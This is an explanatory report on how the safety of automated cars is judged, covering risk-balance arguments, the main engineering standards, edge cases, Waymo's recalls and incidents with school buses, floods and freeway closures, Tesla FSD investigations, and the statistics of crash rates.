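Whether a driving model appears safer than human drivers can depend on the roads and cars used for comparison. Koopman and Widen report that the most dangerous type of road in Pennsylvania has about five times the death rate per mile of the safest. They also warn of what they call a risk subsidy. Suppose the risk is 100 for the average car on the road, 80 for a new car with automatic emergency braking and a human driver, and 90 for the same new car driven by software. The software appears 10% safer than a human driving the average car, but it is 12.5% more dangerous than a human driving the same new car.

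Even with a fair baseline, the total can hide a serious problem. Suppose human drivers in some region cause 100 deaths a year, and automated cars covering the same miles cause 20. Five of the 20 are children hit by cars that drove past a stopped school bus, a kind of death that human drivers there cause about once in ten years. Total deaths have fallen by 80 a year, so the risk balance is clearly positive, but deaths of this kind have risen about fifty-fold.

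Withdrawing the cars for a year would spare about five children but lead to 80 more deaths overall. That is a strong argument against a permanent ban but a poor one for leaving the fault alone, because human driving isn't the only alternative. If engineers can correct the fault, deaths would fall from 20 a year to about 15. If the correction takes a month, stopping the whole fleet for that month would lead to about seven more deaths than keeping it running. Keeping the cars away from school bus routes while the buses run would prevent most of the school bus deaths, probably with far fewer additional deaths than stopping the fleet.

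A fault that nobody can correct or avoid raises the harder question of whether reducing total harm justifies moving risk onto particular people. Koopman and Widen quote the researcher Goodall, who doubts that people would accept a car that kills 1,000 fewer occupants but 100 more pedestrians. They also cite a European Commission report that recommends against increasing the risk to any category of road user, even if total harm falls. No measurement can settle this moral disagreement, but to discuss it people need developers to report harms by kind and by victim as well as in total.

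The absence of unreasonable risk, as US regulators apply it, does not guarantee a positive risk balance either. Koopman imagines a city where every car drives like an average 18-year-old. Investigators might find no specific defect that would justify a recall, but the roads could become more dangerous, because most of today's drivers are older and safer.

Koopman and Widen propose that a car is acceptably safe only if it meets every constraint in a set. These constraints could include a positive risk balance, the absence of unreasonable risk and limits on particular patterns of harm. This would make claims of safety more informative, but somebody would still have to set the limits, and very strict limits for many small groups could keep a fleet off the road even if it would save lives.

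### What the main standards cover

Four documents divide up much of the engineering work. We can see how by asking what went wrong in a case where the car hits the pedestrian who steps out from behind a van.

If a memory error erased the pedestrian from the computer's data, the crash falls under ISO 26262. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the first part of the current second edition, limits the standard to hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the resulting harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could occur and how well the people involved could still avoid it. These ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with the strictest requirements at D. In an ordinary car, the driver can keep many faults under control by braking, but engineers can't count on this in a robotaxi.

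A draft of *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 7*, from the upcoming third edition of ISO 26262, excludes "nominal performance", meaning how well a system does its job when nothing is broken. A car can therefore comply with ISO 26262 and still drive badly.

If every part worked but the network failed to recognise a half-hidden person, the crash falls under ISO 21448. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) covers hazards that arise because a system's specification or performance is inadequate. It therefore also covers the child who runs out 12 metres ahead of a car that only has to stop for people at 20 metres or more. The first edition is still current, although DIN's *Road vehicles*, a project page from the German standards body, dates the start of a revision to October 2025. ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas:

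| | Known to the developer | Unknown to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | Area 1: the car stops for a pedestrian in daylight, as tests showed | Area 4: the car would handle an unusual vehicle correctly, but nobody has tested it |
| Hazardous | Area 2: tests showed that the car brakes late for pedestrians at dusk | Area 3: the car would mistake a person carrying a large mirror for open road, but nobody has thought of it |

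Testing uncovers unknown scenarios, and design changes remove the hazards in known ones. Retraining a learned planner can undo earlier progress, because an update that fixes braking at dusk may also change how the planner responds in a scenario that engineers had already cleared.

Engineers must also decide when area 3 is small enough. Koopman and Widen object that ISO 21448 relies on developers finding enough of the hazards before release, which may be impossible if there are very many kinds of hazard and each is very rare. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of hazardous scenario, each occurring once per 100 million miles. Together they occur once per 100,000 miles. A test programme of 10 million miles would encounter only about 95 kinds, and fixing all 95 would reduce the risk by less than a tenth.

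ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the safety requirements for a vehicle's AI components, the data used to train and test them, and monitoring after release. In the pedestrian example, engineers following it would ask whether the training data included enough people partly hidden by vehicles. The document is a publicly available specification, which needs less consensus than a full ISO standard.

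UL 4600 covers the whole vehicle when it operates without human supervision. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) announced the current edition, which added trucks. The developer must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe for a given use in a given environment. Koopman and Widen report that the standard strongly recommends adding up the risks from all hazards instead of judging each separately. They also point out that the developer's own safety case defines the acceptable level of risk, so the public learns little from a claim to comply with UL 4600 unless the developer discloses that definition.

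Compliance with these four documents mainly supports a process claim. Tests done for ISO 21448 can also support behaviour claims about the scenarios tested. None of the four sets a crash rate that every automated car must meet.

### Does a learned planner break assurance by decomposition?

ISO 26262 relies on decomposition, in which engineers divide a requirement for the vehicle into requirements for its components and verify these separately. Take the requirement that a car at 40 km/h must stop within 16 metres. It leaves about half a second before braking begins. In a modular car, engineers might require perception to report a pedestrian within 0.3 seconds (*φ*₁), the planner to order a stop within another 0.1 seconds (*φ*₂), and the brakes to respond within a further 0.1 seconds and slow the car at 6 metres per second squared (*φ*₃). Simple physics then shows that

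(*φ*₁ and *φ*₂ and *φ*₃) ⇒ *Φ*,

where *Φ* is the requirement for the vehicle. If each component meets its own requirement, the car stops in time.

The argument that an end-to-end model breaks this method goes as follows:

1. Assurance by decomposition needs a specification for each component.
2. An end-to-end model has no specification below the level of the vehicle.
3. Engineers therefore can't use decomposition inside the model.
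4. No other method provides enough evidence about the inside of the model.
5. The evidence must therefore come from the behaviour of the whole system.

ISO 26262 assigns requirements to components whose possible failures engineers can list. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) points out that engineers can't write such a list for a layer in the middle of a driving network, because nobody decided what that layer should do.

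The conclusion does not follow without step 4, which is easy to overlook. *Testing Between the Test Cases* itself seeks a mathematical limit on how far a network's steering can change, although its evidence comes from two simulated roads and a model that only steers. The argument also does not apply to the cameras, computers and brakes, which engineers can still verify separately.

A more common objection is to step 2. Many end-to-end models have extra outputs, such as a list of objects, and engineers can write requirements for these, for instance that the list must include every visible pedestrian within 30 metres. This restores something like *φ*₁.

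It does not restore the whole proof, because the trajectory may not depend on the list. Even if the developer gives the learned planner no information except the list, engineers still have to show that the planner responds correctly to every list it might receive.

Choosing the requirement is also difficult. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, by Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, summarises a 2024 seminar whose participants stressed that safety is a property of the whole system, and that nobody has a systematic way to derive targets for a learned component from the system's safety requirements. Suppose a network misses pedestrians in 1% of images, and the car takes ten images a second. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the same person for half a second, or five images in a row, is one in ten billion. If a network with the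 same error rate per image instead misses one person in a hundred every time, perhaps because of their clothing, the chance is 1%.

Modular cars whose perception is a neural network also have this problem, so the two designs differ less than the argument implies. Engineers can state requirements at the clear boundaries between a modular car's components, but they may still be unable to prove that its perception meets them.

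Another response is to break down the work around the model instead of the model itself. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) divides the safety argument for an end-to-end car using a scheme from manufacturing quality control. *UniSTPA* (2025) looks for unsafe decisions throughout development and operation. In one of its examples, a developer optimises a model for fast cruising at the expense of safe merging from ramps, and the analysis produces a requirement for how developers train the model. Such requirements are useful, but meeting them only supports a claim about the development process. It doesn't establish that the car merges safely, because no physical law connects balanced training goals to safe merging in the way that physics connects braking force to stopping distance.

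The claim that the driving decision itself is safe therefore currently relies mostly on evidence of how the whole system behaves. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of these models, finds that the public evidence still consists mostly of benchmark results.

### The gap between intended and specified behaviour

Whole-system tests also need a specification, because somebody has to decide which behaviour counts as correct. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its specification states.

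"Always stop for a school bus showing red lights" is an incomplete specification because the rule has exceptions. A car at 40 km/h can't stop in time if the lights turn red when the bus is five metres ahead. In many US states the rule doesn't apply to traffic on the other side of a divided road, and a police officer may wave the car past. A human learner fills in most of these exceptions without being told, but a specification has to define each one, including what counts as a divided road and who counts as a police officer.

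Burton and colleagues give three causes for the gap. The environment is too complex and changeable to describe fully, the system is complex and hard to predict, and it takes over decisions that used to depend on human judgement. If the car has no backup driver, the specification also has to cover situations where no action is completely safe.

Developers who train a system on recorded driving don't have to specify the intended behaviour in order to build it. Burton and colleagues argue that there is still "no free lunch", because the developers then have to show that the behaviour it learned matches the intention. Burton and colleagues describe a network that gives an object an 83% probability of being a pedestrian in one video frame and 26% in the next, although a person would see no difference between the frames. Engineers can tell that something is wrong there without a written rule, but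 it is much harder to judge whether a network that slows from 40 to 32 km/h beside parked vans has slowed enough.

Restricting where the car drives can narrow the gap, but it makes the service less useful. Burton and colleagues also describe limiting machine learning to well-defined functions with a restricted effect on safety. That approach is hard to reconcile with an end-to-end planner, which is meant to learn the whole driving decision.

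Foundation models might help people write better specifications. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes using them to draft requirements from sources such as regulations, incident reports and expert knowledge, then filtering the drafts with consistency checks, test evidence and human review. A model could plausibly find the divided-road exception in a state's traffic code, but it could not look up answers that people have never agreed on, such as how much a car should slow down beside every row of parked vans when that delays the traffic behind it.

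## Edge cases and the failures that deployment exposed

An edge case is a situation in which a wrong action could do harm and of which a driving model's training and test data contain few or no examples. A car painted with zebra stripes is rare, but it isn't an edge case by this definition, because a planner can treat it like any other car without doing harm. A pedestrian on a marked crossing isn't one either, because recordings contain many examples, even though the pedestrian could easily come to harm.

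Whether a situation is an edge case depends on the model. Snow, for example, is an edge case for a model trained in Phoenix but not for one trained in Oslo. An event that happens once in a million miles may never happen to a particular driver, but a large fleet can meet it regularly. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened a federal investigation, put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week. At that rate, its cars would meet such an event about twice a week.

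### Four problems with one name

People use "edge case" for at least four problems, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

The most familiar kind of edge case is the rare event, such as a sofa falling off a lorry. More driving helps, but slowly, because most of the extra miles include no such event.

A situation can also combine familiar elements in a new way. A model's training data may include thousands of school buses, police officers and divided roads, but no officer waving traffic past a school bus on a divided road. Thirty familiar elements can form 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, so even a very large set of recordings will lack many combinations.

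A shift in conditions makes many previously rare scenes common at once, as when a street floods or a company moves its service from city streets to freeways. The developer can exclude such conditions from the operational design domain (ODD) if a person or a system can detect when they begin.

In some situations, the meaning of another vehicle's movements matters more than the space around it. In a traffic break, police cars weave across all lanes of a freeway to slow the traffic behind them, for example so that a crew can clear debris ahead. There is often enough space to pass, and a planner that looks for free space could find a smooth, collision-free path through the gap. A human driver understands that the police want everybody to stay behind. More accurate measurements of the gap would not help the planner, but a foundation model's general knowledge about police might.

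### The heavy tail and the chance of something new

Developers often say that driving has a heavy tail, meaning that rare kinds of event together make up a large share of the unusual events a car meets. If the tail were instead light, with each kind of unusual event half as frequent as the next most common kind, the ten most common kinds would account for 99.9% of all unusual events. A developer who handled those ten would be nearly finished.

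Suppose instead that there are a million kinds of events, and that the *k*-th most common kind occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/*k*. The thousand most common kinds account for only 52% of events. Handling ten thousand kinds, which takes ten times as much work, raises the share to 68%. This tail is heavy, and no realistic amount of work on individual kinds will cover all of it.

Nobody has a list of all the kinds, but there is a simple way to estimate how much of the tail a fleet has yet to see. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it for codebreaking during the Second World War. Suppose a fleet has recorded *N* unusual events and sorted them into kinds, and that *N*₁ of these kinds have occurred exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate is

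P(next event is of a kind not seen before) ≈ *N*₁/*N*.

We can see why by removing each event from the record in turn and asking whether it would have been new to someone who had seen only the others. It would have been new if no other event in the record was of the same kind, which is true for *N*₁ of the *N* events.

Suppose a fleet has recorded 1,000 unusual events in 10 million miles, and 60 kinds of event occurred only once. The estimated chance that the next unusual event will be of a new kind is 60/1,000, or 6%. With one unusual event every 10,000 miles, the fleet can expect a new kind about every 167,000 miles. If it drives two million miles a week, it would encounter about twelve new kinds a week at first, and fewer as the list of known kinds grew.

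The estimate assumes that future events come from the same mixture as past ones, so it stops being valid when the company starts driving in a new city or on freeways. It also assumes that events are independent, which they aren't if several cars encounter the same roadworks. The estimate also depends on how events are sorted into kinds. If a labeller files all 60 one-off events under "object in road", it falls to zero with no change in what happens on the road. And it measures only how often new kinds of event occur, not how well the car handles them or the kinds it has met before.

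### Stopped school buses

Waymo's trouble with school buses belongs in that last group, since school buses run every school day. Drivers in Texas and elsewhere in the US must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a hinged sign on its side, is out, because children may be crossing.

Waymo's software already had features to keep its cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A version released on 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. With that version, a car that was stopping or had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the path.

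This explanation comes from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), in which Waymo reported the defect and recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles. In the first known event, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October. After what the company called "successful validation", it installed a fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

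Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers at these encounters. But in a letter that NHTSA published, the school district in Austin, Texas, whose buses carry cameras, counted 19 violations since the start of the school year. Five came after Waymo assured the district, in a letter of 5 November, that updates were in place. In one of the 19, a car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

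Those five violations are weak evidence that the correction failed, because the rollout lasted until 17 November and some of the cars may still have had the old software. Later incidents are harder to explain this way. The district had counted 23 violations by January 2026 (Education Week, 2026), and its spokesperson said that violations had continued after the recall. School Transportation News reported another two or three violations after a four-hour test with two Waymo cars and seven school buses.

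The best-documented later incident had a different immediate cause. On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus that was loading students on the other side of an undivided road. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes how the car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car.

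In this case the software had stopped and asked a remote assistant for help. Correcting how it accounts for a bus behind or beside it would not have prevented the assistant from giving the wrong answer. But the software also contributed to the failure, because it relied on that answer alone to pass extended stop arms that it could presumably have detected. Developers therefore need to test the car and its remote assistants together.

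On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query examines whether a recall solved the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report, says NHTSA opened it because most of the incidents the agency had identified occurred after Waymo said the correction was on every car. Waymo replied that it had significantly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), an unsigned blog post about the agency's filing, reports that NHTSA kept the total number of incidents confidential.

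Without the total, it is hard to tell how much the correction helped. The faulty version was in wide use for only about two months, while the period after the correction lasted most of a year. If, hypothetically, 20 incidents occurred in the 9 weeks before the correction was complete and 30 in the 40 weeks of school after it, most would have come after the correction, but the weekly rate would have fallen by about two thirds. That would suggest that the correction reduced the problem, although Waymo's cars still did not always stop.

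Waymo's reply has a similar weakness. A car receives a citation only if someone records the violation and the police act on it, so eight months without citations suggest improvement but don't prove there were no violations.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed on 6 May, covers 3,791 vehicles. It describes the defect as follows: on faster roads, the car might slow but not stop for a flooded lane it could not safely cross. A car that enters such water can go out of control.

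If that description is right, the car could have scored perfectly on a perception test, because it detected the hazard but then responded wrongly. Choosing the right response is harder than it may appear. The water's surface doesn't show how deep it is, and stopping in a fast lane risks a rear-end collision, so a planner that stopped for every puddle would be dangerous.

On the day of the incident, Waymo narrowed the ODD by using weather information and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. The company listed this as an interim remedy and was still developing a final one when it filed the recall.

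Such a restriction can work well without any change to the driving model, but it depends on correctly predicting where water will collect. It can keep a car off a road that floods in every heavy storm, but it would not help if a water main burst on a dry day. The car would then have to rely on the same decision-making that failed on 20 April.

School districts in Austin and Atlanta urged Waymo to adopt the same type of restriction by not offering rides during school pick-up and drop-off hours, according to Education Week. This would have been more reliable because school timetables are much easier to predict than floods, but it would have removed service at busy times of day.

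### Freeway construction zones

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Its cars had already driven on California highways for years, a spokesperson said in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026).

The first failures Waymo reported were in Phoenix, where one car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs and into construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), another Waymo filing, describes these zones as pre-planned, so information about them existed before the cars arrived. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had added operational measures for closures.

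On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a lane closure and entered lanes with active construction. Waymo stopped freeway driving the next day. In June it recalled 3,871 vehicles, saying that the software had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" had failed to recognise the construction zone.

The updated filing of 2 July, also published by NHTSA, lists Waymo's changes. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards and slow the car when it might already be in one. It also improved the response to emergency vehicles in those zones. Outside the car, Waymo found better ways to identify planned closures and gave remote assistants more scope to help. Every driverless car had the software by 29 June.

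Waymo said its freeway operations began to resume on 25 June, while *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported their return on 29 July. Both dates may be right if the cars first drove without members of the public on board.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, on Interstate 280, a Waymo car tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

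California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo's driverless cars from all freeways in the state on 11 November. It cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. A spokesperson told KQED that the new incidents happened after earlier restrictions and corrective actions, which followed the incidents of 18 May (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*).

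Waymo then paused freeway service in its other markets too, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The company said that the encounters on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions, and that its surface-street service continued safely with more than half a million trips a week, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo also called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter, and continued to test on freeways with specialists at the wheel.

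To resume service in California, Waymo must give the DMV evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations in their operational design domain (ODD). By 18 November the DMV had not said how long its review would take.

The absence of collisions is good news, but it is limited evidence about the danger, because a car that drives at speed through a closed lane may meet nobody one night and a road crew the next. These events do refute the claim that the June software and the new operational measures would keep the cars out of closures. Waymo has not published the tests the software passed before the cars returned to the freeway, so outsiders can't tell whether those tests lacked a closure like the one near Burlingame or included one that looked different to the car.

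### Situations that anyone could have listed

Calling a failure an "edge case" can make it sound like bad luck. A driving instructor asked to list difficult situations would probably mention school buses, roadworks and flooded roads within a few minutes, and developers' catalogues of test scenarios can include all of them. The law on school buses and the closure signs in Phoenix were also in place before the failures, so calling these failures foreseeable doesn't rely on hindsight alone.

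The specific failures were harder to foresee. "Do not obstruct a bus" and "stay stopped for a school bus" are both sensible goals, and Waymo's software apparently followed both until the August update changed a prediction. The freeway recall may have involved a similar conflict, in which the only path that avoided hazards led between the cones. Developers therefore have to test what happens when two correct goals conflict, and repeat those tests even after updates that seem unrelated to either goal.

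An update also brings the same fault to every car. Suppose a confusing closure misleads one human driver in a thousand. If drivers make this mistake independently, the chance that three in a row will make it is one in a billion. Now suppose the closure has the same chance of misleading the first robotaxi, but each later car repeats the previous car's mistake 90% of the time. The chance that three in a row will make it is then about one in 1,200.

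Human drivers' mistakes aren't fully independent either. Badly placed cones can mislead many drivers, and five human drivers passed the school bus in Austin on 12 January. Unlike human drivers, though, copies of a driving model share one set of parameters, and the danger to a road crew grows when car after car comes through the same gap.

Running the same software on every car also has a large advantage. Waymo corrected more than 3,000 cars in under two weeks in November 2025, and nobody can retrain 3,000 human drivers that fast. A car can also keep the rest of the fleet from repeating its mistake, if it detects that something has gone wrong and alerts the others. The three cars near Burlingame suggest that this didn't happen quickly enough there, although the public accounts don't give the time between them.

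Potter also reports Waymo's claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. That claim can be true alongside these cases, because it is about a crash rate and they concern behaviour in particular situations.

### Tesla's supervised system

Failures of Tesla's FSD are harder to interpret because a customer's car has a driver who is supposed to correct the software. Two federal investigations concern different kinds of failure. NHTSA opened one in October 2024, covering about 2.4 million vehicles, after four crashes in which FSD was engaged and sun glare, fog or airborne dust had reduced visibility. One of the cars killed a pedestrian. These crashes involved a shift in conditions, where safety depends on whether the system detects that visibility is too poor for its cameras and warns the driver in time.

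A year later, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that cars using FSD had run red lights or entered lanes for oncoming traffic. Red lights are a routine part of driving, not an edge case. Tesla says FSD requires a fully attentive driver who is ready to take over at any moment. This fairly describes who is responsible under Level 2, but it doesn't establish whether the software chose a dangerous manoeuvre, or whether it left the driver enough time to stop it.

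Investigators can't learn anything about the software from a crash until they establish whether it was engaged, which requires a precise definition of "engaged". A driver who sees a collision coming may brake and switch the system off a second before impact. For this reason, NHTSA requires companies to report serious crashes, such as those that kill someone or set off an airbag, if the system was in use at any time in the previous 30 seconds. At 70 mph, a crash can meet this rule even if the driver had been in full control for the last half mile. Drivers can also press the accelerator while the system steers, which may override its braking.

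The same applies to the pedestrian death on Interstate 80 reported in October 2026. Neither the presence of a Tesla at the scene nor the fact that a car has FSD installed establishes that FSD was engaged. The car's recorded data could show whether the system was steering and braking in the last seconds, and whether the driver overrode it. If FSD was off throughout, the death is not evidence of how FSD drives. If it was on, investigators would still have to separate what the software did from what an attentive driver could have done.

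### Which part of the system failed

Public records rarely identify the component that failed. None of Waymo's three recall filings mentions a foundation model or a vision-language model (VLM). The school bus filing comes closest to naming a cause. It describes a changed prediction method that interacted with a feature for giving way, but does not specify which of these was a neural network or how large it was. In the flood case, the car detected the water, so the fault lay between detection and action. The "and/or" in the freeway filing covers both a failure to recognise the cones and a poor choice after recognising them. On 12 January, a person made the immediate error.

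These cases therefore neither show that using a large model caused the failures nor rule it out. A car with a hand-written planner could also rank two goals in the wrong order, and a small network could also overlook a cone. But Waymo says that its VLM helps the car to understand scenes such as a police officer directing traffic, and a traffic break is a closely related scene. On Interstate 280, the VLM may have failed to recognise what the police were doing, its hint may have come too late, or the planner may have given a correct hint too little weight.

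Engineers with the car's logs could distinguish between these explanations by replaying the scene in simulation with a correct and timely hint.

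## What miles on the road can prove

Miles on public roads are the most direct evidence of how often a fleet causes harm. They test the complete car among real people, so nobody has to assume that a test track resembles a city. But serious crashes are rare, so a fleet has to drive a very long way before their number, or their absence, is good evidence of the fleet's safety.

### The rule of three

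Suppose a fleet has driven *n* miles without a single crash of some kind. Its true crash rate may still be above zero, because the fleet may have been lucky. If every mile carries the same small probability *λ* of such a crash, regardless of what happened on the other miles, the chance of *n* miles without one is

(1 − *λ*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*λn*).

The chance of no crashes is 5% when *λn* = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. If the crash rate were above 3/*n*, the fleet would have had more than a 95% chance of at least one crash. Statisticians therefore use 3/*n* as the 95% upper bound on the rate, a shortcut called the rule of three.

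Waymo's Safety Impact Hub, a website that compares the company's crashes with those of human drivers, lists 8.6 million rider-only miles (miles with no human driver in the car) in Atlanta through June 2026. There were no serious-injury crashes in those miles, so the hub reports a 100% reduction. But the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.35 such crashes per million miles, which is higher than Atlanta's human benchmark of 0.22. A fleet that crashed at the benchmark rate would have had a 15% chance of the same record. In Los Angeles, Waymo's cars also had no serious-injury crashes, but they drove 67 million miles. The upper bound there is 0.045, well below the benchmark of 0.15, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

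### The RAND calculation

Deaths are much rarer than serious injuries. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report that the RAND Corporation published in 2016, calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. Crashes in the US killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. If *R* is the probability of driving a mile without a death, the confidence *C* after *n* miles without a death is

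*C* = 1 − *R*ⁿ, so *n* = ln(1 − *C*)/ln(*R*).

With *R* = 0.9999999891 and *C* = 0.95, *n* is 275 million miles. The rule of three gives the same answer, since 3 divided by a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles is 275 million miles.

A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death along the way would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths, to measure its death rate to within 20%.

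"Driving to Safety", a 2016 RAND report, concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety by test-driving before release. It calculated that cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate was no higher than that of human drivers. The conclusion still holds for a small test fleet, but Waymo now drives more than 4 million miles a week, enough to cover 275 million in less than 16 months. Because these are miles of commercial service, the evidence about deaths arrives long after the decision to put the cars on the road.

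### Three serious crashes against a benchmark of 58

Waymo's cars drove 271.3 million rider-only miles across five metropolitan areas through June 2026. Waymo reports 0.01 crashes with serious or fatal injuries per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers. It also reports 55 fewer such crashes, a 94.8% reduction, which implies about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58.

Chance could easily have made the three crashes two or five. If crashes occur independently and at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of *k* crashes is e^(−*μ*)*μ*ᵏ/*k*! when the average is *μ*. The upper end of the 95% interval is the average at which three or fewer crashes would have a probability of only 2.5%:

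e^(−*μ*)(1 + *μ* + *μ*²/2 + *μ*³/6) = 0.025, so *μ* ≈ 8.77.

The same reasoning for three or more crashes gives a lower end of 0.62. Dividing both ends by 271.3 million miles gives 0.002 to 0.032 crashes per million miles, which is 85% to 99% below the benchmark. The size of the reduction is uncertain, but luck can't account for it, because a fleet with an average of 58 crashes would have three or fewer less than once in a billion billion tries.

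The same calculation works for the hub's figures on more common harms. The counts below are derived from its published reductions, and the intervals do not include uncertainty in the human benchmark.

| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
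| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

The count of three may be slightly too low. Waymo (2025) classifies an injury as serious only on the basis of a police report, because the human figures also come from police reports. If the report hasn't arrived before publication, Waymo marks the crash as "unknown" on the hub. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a federal filing about one crash that may be missing from the count. In June 2026, a speeding SUV hit a Waymo car waiting at a red light in Scottsdale, Arizona, and the SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries. Even if five more crashes belonged in the count, the reduction would still be 86%, with an interval of 73% to 94%.

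The estimate has risen slowly, from 92% after 170 million miles (Waymo, March 2026) to 94% after 220 million (Waymo, June 2026). These figures suggest that the number of serious crashes stayed at about three while the cars drove another 100 million miles, in which human drivers would have had about 20 more. The cars may have become safer, but late police reports could explain part of the apparent improvement.

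### Why the same miles say little about deaths

At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, about three people would die in 271.3 million miles of human driving. If nobody had died in any crash involving a Waymo car over that distance, the rule of three would put the upper bound at 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, about the human rate. So the mileage that shows a large reduction in serious injuries could barely show that Waymo's cars match human drivers on deaths, even with a perfect record. The national rate is only a rough guide, because it includes freeways and country roads. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts that rate between 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014.

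Waymo counts deaths in its "serious injury or worse" category. It says it does not report them separately because its cars have not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. The company also argues that its cars avoid leading causes of fatal crashes, such as speeding, drunk driving and distraction. This makes a reduction in deaths plausible, but there is not yet enough driving data to confirm it.

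A raw count of crashes would reveal little about the software, as one death in Dallas shows. On 7 August 2026, a car hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to police in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026). The hub's figures omit this crash because they end in June and do not cover Dallas. A similar crash in Phoenix would normally count, since the hub includes crashes regardless of who caused them.

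A single event can also change the serious-injury count considerably. In Phoenix on 16 November, an oncoming vehicle hit a stopped Waymo and pushed it into a second Waymo. The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection* says one person had life-threatening injuries, reportedly the driver of the oncoming vehicle. The hub counts crashed vehicles, so this crash could raise the total from three to five.

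### How Waymo makes the comparison

Waymo has to report even minor crashes to NHTSA, while the human figures come from police reports, which miss many crashes. The hub therefore focuses on crashes that cause injuries or deploy airbags. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, so Waymo raises the human injury benchmark to account for them. Without this correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers would be about 74% instead of 82%. The benchmarks for serious injuries and airbag deployments are not corrected this way, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

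Location matters even more. The human benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco but 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo uses human crash and mileage data from the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It can't match the time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so the benchmark is too strict if Waymo's cars do a larger share of their driving then than people do, and too lenient if they do a smaller share.

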